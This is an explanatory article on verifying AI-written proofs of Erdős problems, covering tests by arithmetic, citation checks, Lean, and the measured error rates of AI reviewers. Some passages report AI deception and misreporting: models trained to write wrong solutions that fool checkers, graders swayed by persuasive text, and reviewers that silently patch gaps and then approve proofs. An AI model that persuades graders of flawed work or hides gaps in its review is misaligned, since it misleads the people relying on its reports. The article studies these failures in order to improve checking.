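# Checking AI-Generated Solutions to Erdős Problems Without a Specialist's Background

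## The Erdős problems and what has to be checked

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mostly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections. He wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed problems in print, in letters and in conversation. Most of these problems can be stated in a sentence or two. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he often promised to pay the first solver with his own money, offering $10 or $25 as a token and thousands for a question he thought important or hard. The website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* paraphrases him as saying that a good problem can "isolate an essential difficulty in a particular area" and so give mathematicians a benchmark for their progress.

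Problem 1 is typical. It is one of the oldest, dating from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and it stayed open until 2026, although a schoolchild can follow the question. Take a set of *n* positive whole numbers, none larger than *N*, such that no two different selections from the set add up to the same total. How small can *N* be? For four numbers, the set 1, 2, 4, 8 works with *N* = 8, and 3, 5, 6, 7 works with *N* = 7. Erdős asked whether *N* must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, that is, whether there is a constant *c* > 0 such that *N* ≥ *c*·2ⁿ for every such set.

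### The site and its counts

"Erdős problem" now usually means a question that Erdős posed or popularised and that has a number on erdosproblems.com. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom launched the site in 2023 with a couple of hundred problems, mainly to keep track of them for himself. In the site's FAQ, he explains that he does not want every question Erdős ever asked. He includes any question that carried a prize or appeared on one of Erdős's published problem lists, but usually leaves out a remark at the end of a technical lemma asking whether the bound can be improved. He also reworded many of the questions because he found the originals hard to follow or too long.

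The list has grown while people have been solving its problems, so its totals are hard to interpret. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems tracks the public database behind the site, which Bloom maintains with Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. Willems's latest snapshot is from 17 October 2026.

| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
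| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 640 |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

In thirteen months, the number of solved problems rose by 224 and the number of unsolved problems rose by five. By Willems's monthly figures, the increase in solved problems includes 54 that entered the database with a solution already attached, and it is net of six occasions when a problem lost its solved status. Counts by different people also differ by a few problems, partly because the database has more than two labels. *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) lists six statuses besides "open" that someone might reasonably count as open, including problems that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle.

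The label "open" means that nobody has yet told the site about a solution. Bloom warns that readers should not assume a problem listed as open is in fact unsolved, and should search the literature before putting serious effort into it. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model over 700 "open" problems in January 2026, it reported solutions to four and forgotten published solutions to nine more.

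### Why AI developers turned to the list

Much of the problems' appeal was convenience. Erdős scattered his questions over more than a thousand papers, and once Bloom had put them in one place, anyone could paste a short, self-contained statement into a chatbot. Many of the questions are also in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory (the study of networks of points and links), which have been more accessible to language models than other areas. The difficulty varies widely too. Some problems are central to whole fields and others take an afternoon for somebody who knows the right trick, so models at almost any level of ability had something within reach.

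The problems also had no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom count this as an advantage of open problems, because a model cannot recite a solution that does not exist. The argument is sound for famous problems that specialists have worked on for decades, but much weaker for obscure ones, where "open" may only mean that nobody has looked. The lack of a key also makes solutions harder to check. An examiner marks an ordinary mathematics test by comparing answers with the key, but here someone has to judge each solution on its own.

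AI can now solve some of these problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is Problem 90 on the site and one of the best known. Adamczewski and Bloom group it with Problems 146 and 183 as famous questions with long histories of partial results, and describe their solution by AI as a watershed. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then settled Problem 1 (the answer is no). By October, AI solutions extended well beyond Erdős problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI release covering 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, out of about 4,000 that its model attempted.

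People who can read the results have become scarce. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that many users now have an AI system write a proof, check it and turn it into a paper of 100 or 200 pages, although "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it." Some users do seek expert review. Liam Price, who left college before finishing and has since co-written a paper with Tao on Problem 1196, says that he lacks the mathematics to verify what he gets from the models. He relies on a friend, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, to help him find mathematicians who can.

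Bloom has also objected to the use of his list as a scoreboard. The problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much previous effort they had received. Many of those that AI solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the site revived them, and simple adaptations of well-known techniques were enough to solve them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contrasts the label "Erdős problem", which hides these differences, with "Millennium Prize Problem", which refers only to questions of one rank. By Bloom's rough estimate, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the top calibre by August 2026, when the site listed 565 solutions of every kind and origin.

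To remedy this, he made a shorter list of the 68 open conjectures he thought most significant and difficult. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, including Problem 1, and the computing cost more than $220,000 in all. He admits that the selection reflects his own taste, but he fixed it in advance, and the failures are recorded along with the successes.

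Tao started a public wiki page, *AI contributions to Erdős problems*, to log what AI systems have done with the problems, including new solutions, literature searches, and translations of known proofs into computer-checkable form. It is the natural place to look up a claim. Two of the warnings at the top of the page apply to any total drawn from it: people report successes far more readily than failures, and the problems differ so much in difficulty that the number solved is a poor way to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao making the first point again in a lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not," and add that this leaves a count of successes without the total number of attempts.

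Even a total with a denominator can mislead, because the same work can honestly be counted in several ways. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems. The agent had resolved four of the seven beyond dispute. The site now counts a fifth as solved, though that depended on how one word was read. The other two are still open, because the agent had settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

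### Proofs and things one can check by calculation

A proof is a sequence of statements ending in the claim, where each statement follows from earlier ones, definitions, or proven results. If any step fails, the claim is unproved. Journals print informal proofs, which omit steps that a reader trained in the field can fill in. An outsider who cannot fill in a gap cannot tell whether it is a harmless omission or hides a false step.

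Some claims can be checked without such reading. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it divides it at least twice. The consecutive numbers 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3² are both powerful, and Problem 364 is the conjecture that three consecutive numbers never are. If an AI system produced three, anyone could confirm it by factorising them on a laptop, and this would disprove the conjecture regardless of the system's reasoning. If the system claimed instead that no such triple exists, only an argument could establish it, because there are infinitely many triples to check. Problem 647 asks whether a number with a certain property exists beyond 24, so one example would prove the answer is yes, but only an argument could show it is no.

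Convenient cases like these make up only 40 of the 645 unresolved problems in Willems's snapshot, about six per cent. Of the 40, 25 are labelled "falsifiable" (a finite counterexample could refute them), seven "verifiable" (a finite example could prove them), and eight "decidable" (somebody has reduced them to a finite, though perhaps enormous, computation).

Some counterexamples also cannot be checked by calculation. Refuting the conjecture in Problem 1 requires a proof that for every fraction, however small, some set of *n* numbers has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ. A single set whose largest member is 0.2·2ⁿ would beat the best earlier construction, which reached about 0.22·2ⁿ, and a computer could in principle confirm that all its totals differ. But the conjecture could still be true with a smaller constant, say *c* = 0.1. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Astra's proof does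 not specify how large *n* must be before a given fraction is reached, so a checker cannot read off a set and test it. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. The share that a non-specialist could confirm by arithmetic is presumably smaller.

All other solutions can be checked in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small core of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof, and its result is valid even if nobody has followed the argument. Someone must first write the problem itself in Lean, and the kernel checks the proof against that formal statement. According to Willems, 313 of the 576 resolved problems have a solution in Lean, as do five that the database still lists as unresolved, since a Lean proof may arrive before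 a person has reviewed it.

### Four questions inside the word "solved"

When somebody announces that an AI system has solved an Erdős problem, the announcement runs together four claims that can fail separately:

1. Is the argument valid?
2. Does it answer the question that Erdős intended?
3. Is the answer new?
4. Does it matter?

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and Price had obtained from a chatbot. He wrote that they believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had resolved on its own. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. The objection was about the result's novelty rather than the proof's logic, so even a successful check in Lean would not have answered it.

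Of the four questions, validity is the hardest for an outsider to judge when the proof is informal, because checking it by reading takes knowledge of the field. But validity is also the only one a machine can settle outright, when there is a finite object to test or a Lean proof to run. So a person with no training in number theory may be surer that an argument is valid than that it answers the right question.

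A checker has to understand the problem to judge whether a proof addresses what Erdős meant. This takes far less mathematics than understanding the proof, though sometimes more than the wording suggests. The DeepMind result that depended on the meaning of one word concerned Problem 741, and the word was "density", a measure of how large a share of the whole numbers a set takes up. Mathematicians define density in several ways, and Adamczewski and Bloom report that the agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while the question is still open under a third. A careful amateur can notice that a word has several meanings, but to decide which one Erdős had in mind, they may have to go back to his papers and ask somebody who knows the subject.

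A claim to be first is easier to refute than to confirm. One earlier solution refutes it, and whoever finds that solution need not follow the new proof. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the earlier result may be in a paper that uses different vocabulary, where only a specialist would recognise it. The prize money also depends on novelty. The Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems*, which sets out the terms on which a nonprofit still honours Erdős's rewards, requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and no previous solution in a similar venue.

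Experts have to judge whether a result matters, and they will not always agree. A non-specialist can look at the prize, which Bloom considers a reasonable guide to how hard or interesting Erdős thought a problem was, although Erdős was not always consistent about the amounts. Bloom's selection of 68 includes many problems without a prize and leaves out some with large ones. Solving a famous problem does not guarantee an interesting proof, since it may take only a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. The kernel has already verified that Astra's five solutions are valid. Bloom has written informal accounts of them for the site, which he and Adamczewski describe as placeholders until human experts prepare a proper paper.

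## Testing an argument you cannot follow, by hand and with AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads an informal proof and judges whether it is correct. The clearest measurement of how reliable these judgements are on Erdős problems comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Over a week in December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran its agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia's own AI reviewer passed 212 answers as potentially correct.

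Human graders, most of them not experts in the relevant fields, then took over. The team prioritised speed at this stage, which may have made the judgements noisier. The graders left 27 candidates for the team's specialists, who vetted them carefully. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, meaning that the proof was valid under some literal reading of the problem. Only 13 of the 63 were meaningfully correct, meaning that they answered the question Erdős intended.

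So only 31.5% of the proofs this reviewer passed were valid. It also passed at least 22% of the flawed answers. Feng and colleagues did not grade the 488 answers it held back, but if all of them were flawed, there were 625 flawed answers in total, and the reviewer passed 137 of them. If any of the 488 were correct or were admissions of failure, the percentage is higher than 22.

Nobody knows how many correct proofs the process discarded. Some may be among the 488, and others among the 137. The specialists concentrated on 27 answers, so at least 110 of the "flawed" verdicts seem to rest on the first graders alone. The specialists could catch bad proofs that these graders had accepted, but could not recover good ones that they had rejected.

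The rates also come from one system in one week of 2025. Newer models write better proofs, but checkers will seldom find the same figure for them because developers mostly announce successes.

### Tests that need no specialist training

Showing that a proof is wrong is easier than confirming that it is right. A checker who cannot follow the whole argument can still pick out one statement and try to disprove it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a false statement may look correct, and that every later step may follow correctly from it.

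The simplest test is to put small numbers into a formula. Problem 397 concerns the numbers C(*m*), where C(*m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many cases where a product of these numbers equals a product of different ones. Aletheia answered no, and gave a formula that it claimed holds for every *k* from 3 upwards:

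C(*k*) · C(2*k* − 2) · C(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = C(*k* − 1) · C(2*k*) · C(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1)

For *k* = 3, the formula becomes C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49). The numbers C(50) and C(49) have about thirty digits each, but the first is exactly 3.96 times the second. Dividing both sides by C(49) leaves 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right, so the formula holds for *k* = 3.

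Suppose the model had written 49 and 48 instead of 50 and 49. The left side would be about 5,542.86, which is wrong by one part in 5,000. A checker who rounded to three figures would miss the error, so these tests need exact arithmetic, which any computer algebra program provides.

If this formula holds for six different values of *k*, it holds for every *k*, though checking a few small cases is not usually enough to prove a formula. Dividing the left side by the right and cancelling leaves one polynomial in *k* of degree five over another, and two such polynomials that agree at six values of *k* are identical.

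Testing extreme values catches a different kind of mistake. Aletheia's solution to Problem 1051 uses the fact that for whole numbers *b* < *c*, the fraction 1/(*bc*) is at most 1/*b* − 1/*c*. According to Feng and colleagues, the raw output wrongly used "less than" instead of "at most" in this part of the proof. The natural extreme case to test is a pair of consecutive numbers. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 3, both sides equal 1/6, so "less than" is false. The mistake was harmless because the rest of the argument needs only "at most".

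The same problem shows why a checker should ask where the proof uses each of the problem's conditions. It concerns whole numbers *a*₁ < *a*₂ < … that grow fast enough for their number of digits to at least roughly double at each step. The question is whether the sum 1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + … must be irrational, that is, not a fraction of two whole numbers. Without the growth condition, the answer is no, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … gives 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + …, which equals 1. A proof that never used the growth condition would therefore also prove that 1 is irrational, so it would contain an error.

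Aletheia's proof passes this test. It ends by showing that a number *L*, which measures how fast the sequence grows, is at most 1. This is a contradiction because the growth condition makes *L* greater than 1. For 1, 2, 3, …, *L* is exactly 1, so no contradiction arises. Anyone can search a document for where a proof uses a condition, although the proof may also use it without stating it, through a theorem it cites.

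Citations deserve the most attention because language models so often get them wrong. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models contained some error when nothing in the system checked them. The models invented theorems, credited results to the wrong papers, and gave dead links. For each citation, the paper's own system checks whether the source exists, whether its title and authors match, whether the quoted statement appears at the place given and in the same words, and whether the proof has met all the theorem's conditions. Only the last check requires any mathematics, and sometimes it doesn't require much.

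Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 is a real example. The problem takes *n* points in the plane and counts, for each point, how many different distances separate it from the others. It then asks, in effect, how small the *j*-th smallest of these counts can be, and whether that minimum, measured as a multiple of √*n*, grows without limit as *j* increases. Aletheia's proof draws circles around *j* of the points and applies a theorem that limits how often points can lie on curves. It cited the theorem as number 2.1 in a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, and Feng and colleagues could find no such result. A 1998 paper by the same two authors does contain a similar theorem. For *m* points and *n* curves, it limits the number of times a point lies on a curve to a constant times

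*m*^(*k*/(2*k*−1)) · *n*^((2*k*−2)/(2*k*−1)) + *m* + *n*

where *k* must be chosen so that only a limited number of the curves can pass through any *k* points. Aletheia had used 2/3 for both exponents. Putting *k* = 2 into the formula gives exactly these values, so the next thing to check is whether *k* = 2 is allowed. It suits straight lines, since only one line passes through two points. But any number of circles can pass through two points, and it takes three points to fix a circle. So *k* must be 3, and the correct exponents are 3/5 and 4/5. A checker can discover this with school geometry and a little substitution, without knowing why the theorem is true.

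The error did not invalidate the proof. With the wrong exponents, the argument shows that the quantity in question is at least a constant times √*j*, and correcting them changes √*j* to the fourth root of *j*. For *j* = 10,000, the square root is 100 and the fourth root is 10, but both roots grow without limit as *j* increases, which is all the problem requires. A bad citation is therefore a reason to stop and ask, but it only sometimes refutes the proof. The damage was worse in Problem 1040, where Aletheia answered the second part by citing a partial result that holds only under additional assumptions. Feng and colleagues discarded that part.

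When a proof is long, a checker can have an AI system split it into short lemmas, each with its assumptions and conclusion written out. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a flawed proof of a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early lemma showed that a certain set of numbers cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma used this as though it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. In the original proof, the two statements were far apart, and nothing prompted a reader to compare them. When they are side by side, a reader needs no advanced mathematics to see the mistake, because the set {1, −2} never contains a number together with its negative, yet its members have different signs.

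Splitting the proof carries a risk, because the AI system may repair or add a gap while rewriting. An and colleagues found that models tend to write out easy steps at length and pass over the hardest one with "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify". If a lemma's entire proof is one such sentence, the checker should ask for the full argument.

### How people use AI reviewers

The easiest method is to paste a proof back into the chatbot that wrote it. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Price and Barreto routinely do this, having ChatGPT look for its own errors and try again until it replies that the proof looks correct. The revisions may well improve the proof, but stopping at the first approval makes that approval weaker evidence that the proof is correct. Suppose that every version is flawed and that the chatbot approves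 30% of flawed proofs. If its verdicts are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of five versions is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

A chatbot reviewing its own proof tends to accept its earlier reasoning again if that reasoning is still in the conversation. An and colleagues first tried to avoid this by sending the proof to the same model in a separate session, but it still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs because both sessions reasoned in the same ways.

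Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, used fresh copies of the same models as reviewers on a larger scale. They took 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, and OpenAI models up to GPT-6 Astra Pro produced proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of them. A fresh copy of the model that produced each answer then reviewed it, and 84% passed. The researchers did not ask experts to check the answers, and they are careful not to call the 84% correct.

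You can infer very little from a pass rate about how many proofs were correct until somebody has measured the reviewer's errors. If the reviewer passes 90% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones, a pass rate of 84% implies that 90% of the proofs were correct. If it passes 96% and 62%, which are real figures for one model, given below, the same pass rate implies that about 64% were correct.

Some systems, such as Aletheia, have a built-in reviewer. The reviewer in QED, an open-source system described by An and colleagues, first compares the statement proved with the original problem word by word, then checks the citations and overall structure, and only then checks the logic step by step. In one configuration, the system produced 214 candidate proofs across 18 research projects. The reviewer accepted 17, and the specialists who had posed the problems accepted all 17.

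This is a far better record than Aletheia's, even though the same model, GPT-5.5, both wrote and reviewed the proofs, so strict procedure may make up for some of the bias. But 17 proofs is a small sample. Even if the review wrongly accepted one proof in seven on average, all 17 would still be correct about 7% of the time. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

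### How often AI reviewers are wrong

To measure a reviewer's errors, researchers need proofs that experts have marked. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and had people with doctoral training in mathematics mark each one. They then gave the proofs to 11 AI models to review. Because a reviewer can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason, they also measured how often the reviewer's explanation agreed with the expert's. The table shows results for four of the models.

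| AI reviewer | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof, but also 62% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter with both kinds. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs, about two thirds of which contained faulty reasoning, such as a false claim or an unjustified leap. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that were plausible and hard to judge, so the error rates may be higher than for an average proof. But the problems come from courses and examinations,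 and research proofs are harder.

An AI reviewer's objections therefore also need testing. If a reviewer says a step is false, the checker can ask for a specific counterexample and check it by calculation. An objection about rigour or missing detail that comes without a counterexample may be one of GPT-5.5's 94.

There is much less data on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues used 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single plain review by GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and about a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had found. Splitting each proof into short modules and reviewing each one separately raised the share found to 66%, which is only about three more errors. A larger test, on 100 published papers whose authors had later corrected an error, gives better support for the modular method, which again found more errors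 than a plain review. After eight rounds with a smaller model, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found two failure patterns in all the AI reviewers it tested on competition proofs. Sometimes the reviewer repeats a flawed step word for word and approves it. Other times it supplies a missing argument itself and passes the proof without mentioning the gap. One of the paper's prompts makes use of this second habit by instructing the model to repair the proof, then mark the original proof wrong if the repair was more than trivial. A non-specialist can copy this prompt directly.

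The wording of the request matters a good deal. Naik and colleagues found that one strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and flawed proofs) by 27.3%, mainly because the model began to reject correct proofs. So a harsh review from a model that was asked to be harsh is little evidence that a proof is flawed.

The way a solution is written also affects the verdict. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that all 14 models tested often gave inflated marks to wrong mathematical solutions when the text contained persuasive language. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that adding an ordinary explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rate at which AI judges rejected it by about 13 percentage points on average, and that a deliberately persuasive explanation was no more misleading. The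 test used tasks with images rather than proofs, and two recent models rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was added. But the risk may still apply to proofs, because a proof is itself a plausible explanation of its conclusion. A checker can at least delete remarks such as "this has been carefully verified" and any mention of who wrote the proof before submitting it for review.

A checker can also measure how often an AI reviewer is wrong before relying on it. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of AI systems on theoretical computer science, used 50 proofs that experts had judged correct and 50 they had judged incorrect to develop the instructions for its AI reviewer. Anyone can run a smaller test with proofs already known to be correct or incorrect. The result will be rough. If a reviewer passes 15 of 50 flawed proofs (30%), its true rate of passing flawed proofs could easily be anywhere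 between 17% and 43%.

### What a second reviewer adds

Of the 200 graded answers that Aletheia's reviewer had passed, 63 were technically correct and 137 were flawed. If a second AI reviewer passed 90% of correct answers and 30% of flawed ones (illustrative figures), it would pass about 57 of the 63 and 41 of the 137. Of the 98 answers with two approvals, 57 (58%) would be correct.

The starting odds that a proof is correct are 63 to 137, or 0.46. The reviewer is three times as likely to pass a correct proof as a flawed one (90% against 30%), so a pass multiplies the odds by three, to 1.38, which is the same 58%. The real rates for GPT-5.5 in the study by Kong and colleagues also give 58%. Those for Claude Opus 4.8 give only 42%, because it passes nearly every proof, so a pass is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

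Rejection is more informative. The second reviewer rejects about 6 correct proofs and 96 flawed ones, so a proof it rejects has only a 6% chance of being correct.

How far you can trust a reviewer's approval depends as much on how often such attempts are correct as on the reviewer's accuracy. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 attempts at two hard Olympiad-level problems, all of them wrong. It rejected 41 and accepted seven, so it judged most attempts correctly but was wrong every time it accepted one. Nearly all attempts at a very hard open problem will also be wrong, so even an accurate reviewer can be wrong most of the times it accepts a proof.

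The 58% figure also depends on the assumption that the second reviewer passes 30% of the 137 flawed proofs that got past the first. That rate is for flawed proofs in general. If the second reviewer tends to overlook the same errors as the first, it will pass more than 30% of these. In the next table, the pass rate for correct proofs stays at 90% and the rate for these flawed proofs varies.

| Share of the 137 flawed proofs that the second reviewer passes | Flawed proofs left | Chance that a proof with two passes is correct |
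|---|---|---|
| 30% (no shared mistakes) | 41 | 58% |
| 50% | 69 | 45% |
| 70% | 96 | 37% |
| 90% | 123 | 32% |

In the last row, the second opinion adds nothing. A third reviewer with the original rates and independent errors would raise 58% to about 81%, but one that always agreed with the second would leave it at 58%.

Repeated review by one model comes close to this worst case. Kong and colleagues built a specialised reviewer that wrongly accepted 23% of flawed proofs in a single pass. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would have survived, but 15% did. Acceptance of valid proofs barely changed (81.4% to 79.4%), which suggests that the eight passes mostly produced the same judgement. In the test with GPT-5, a majority vote over five judgements did not fix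 the problem. Barkallah and colleagues found that repeating a plain review of research proofs hardly increased the number of errors found.

Switching to another company's model should help more, but how much is uncertain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This happens more when they share a developer or a design, and also when both are accurate, which is a drawback for a checker who wants the two best reviewers available. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even models of two different kinds made mistakes in the same places. Neither study is about proofs, but nothing suggests that proofs are an exception. Comparing the reviewers' verdicts will not reveal a consistent error they share, because they will never contradict each other on it, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared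 Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

Asking different questions seems to work better than asking one question repeatedly. Naik and colleagues had an AI system search for prompts that would help a small open model find the errors in 140 flawed competition proofs. Their strictest prompt caught 108 of the flawed proofs, while twelve prompts with different approaches together caught 137. The search had used those same 140 proofs, so the second figure overstates how well the method works, and individual prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. To decide whether a proof was correct, they therefore built a second set of twelve reviews and accepted the proof if at least eight approved it. This made all the smaller models more accurate on all three collections of proofs they tried.

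The best rule for combining verdicts depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) combined the verdicts of three cheap models on Olympiad proofs. Requiring all three to agree gave the most reliable passes, with about 86% of the accepted proofs correct, while a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs. Someone about to announce a solution should prefer the unanimous rule. But Grayzel's models had a correct proof and a marking scheme to compare with, and neither exists for an open problem.

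Approval from AI reviewers is a weaker kind of evidence than a formal proof, however many of them agree. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose senior authors include Tao, states that a model's critique does not have the same standing as a proof assistant's check.

### How well people judge fluent mathematics

Human readers are also easier to mislead than they might expect. The mathematician Lauren Williams told Castelvecchi that AI models can produce "something that looks pretty convincing" and that checking it for mistakes takes a lot of time. Few experiments have tested how easily readers are misled, and the main one is old and used very easy mathematics.

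In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave 75 people solutions to grade-school word problems and 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). Training a model only to reach correct answers helped it solve more problems, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one that acted as a checker. They rewarded the large model in one role for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and in a second role for wrong solutions that fooled the checker. Over several rounds of this training, people became better at judging the solutions it wrote in the first role.

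People also became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive solutions, although this result comes from a ten-person pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. If it holds, text that a model has learned to make convincing can fool both people and small AI checkers. When writing honest solutions, the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Two years later, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) worked on reducing that loss. Barkallah and colleagues see their short modules as another way to make proofs easier to check, and suggest training models to write in that format from the start.

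It is unclear how much of this carries over to an Erdős problem. A checker may have weeks rather than 45 seconds, and can use a computer. But a non-specialist checker does not understand all the mathematics, as the people in the experiment did. Qualified graders with more time seem much more confident. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked a large collection of model-written proofs and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain. This measures their confidence rather than their accuracy, and they had a reference solution where one existed.

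Mathematicians also rely on a sense, built up over years, of which human-written papers are dependable. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) discusses what happens to this when the author is a machine, using the hypothetical example of an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. A reader who trusts one of these papers will nearly always be right. But mathematicians build on earlier results, and if a theorem depends on 69 such papers and errors occur at random, there is only about an even chance that all 69 are correct.

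## Whether the problem as written is the one Erdős meant

A valid proof settles only the problem as written, which may not be the one Erdős meant. Of the 63 technically correct answers in Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems, 50 (79%) answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Feng and colleagues call these answers mathematically meaningless, and many were also trivial. The longest and hardest part of the study was working out what the problems meant and whether somebody had already solved them. Before that work, the team's count of meaningfully correct answers was substantially higher than the final 13.

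### How the wording goes wrong

Most of the trouble came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which meanings he uses, but nobody had given Aletheia these explanations, so it often used a different meaning.

One such term was "convolution". The convolution of two functions *f* and *g* at a number *n* is the sum of the products *f*(*a*)·*g*(*b*) over certain pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. Additive convolution uses the pairs with *a* + *b* = *n*, and Dirichlet convolution uses the pairs with *a*·*b* = *n*. If both functions always equal 1, the sum counts the pairs. For *n* = 7, additive convolution gives 6 (1 + 6, 2 + 5 and so on), and Dirichlet convolution gives 2 (1 × 7 and 7 × 1). A proof about one kind of convolution may not apply to the other.

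The word "complete" also has more than one meaning. In *Subset Sums*, Fox (2024) calls a sequence complete if every whole number beyond some point is a sum of distinct terms, and entirely complete if every positive whole number is. Some writers use plain "complete" for the second property. "Strongly complete" usually means that the sequence stays complete after you delete any finite number of terms. The powers of 2 are entirely complete, because every positive whole number can be written in binary, but they are not strongly complete, because every sum is even once you delete the 1.

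Missing definitions caused many of the 50 failures, so such failures should be less common when the prompt includes the site's definitions. A checker can ask for the prompt to find out which definitions it included.

Authors also omit conditions that seem too obvious to state. Problem 978 takes a polynomial *f* of degree *k* and asks whether infinitely many of its values are free of (*k* − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's library of problems written in Lean, reports that several attempts to formalize this problem showed that it needed more conditions. One is that *k* > 3. If *k* = 3, then *k* − 2 = 1, so no prime may divide the value and it must be 1 or −1, which happens only finitely often.

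A second condition rules out polynomials such as *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)(*n* + 4) + 8. This polynomial has degree 5, so the question is whether its values are free of cubes. The product of five consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 8, so every value is divisible by 8 = 2³ and none is free of cubes. Without the extra conditions, either example would have "disproved" the conjecture in a few lines.

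Open-ended questions are harder to repair. Problem 731 asks for a "reasonable" function that approximates, for almost all *n*, the smallest whole number that does not divide C(*n*), the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. For *n* = 3, C(3) = 20 and the smallest number that does not divide it is 3. If every function counts as reasonable, "the smallest number that does not divide C(*n*)" is an exact answer, but it only restates theQuestion. Under one precise definition of "reasonable", no such function exists. The answer therefore depends heavily on the definition chosen. Open-endedness was one reason the graders in the DeepMind study could not mark 12 of Aletheia's answers as correct or incorrect.

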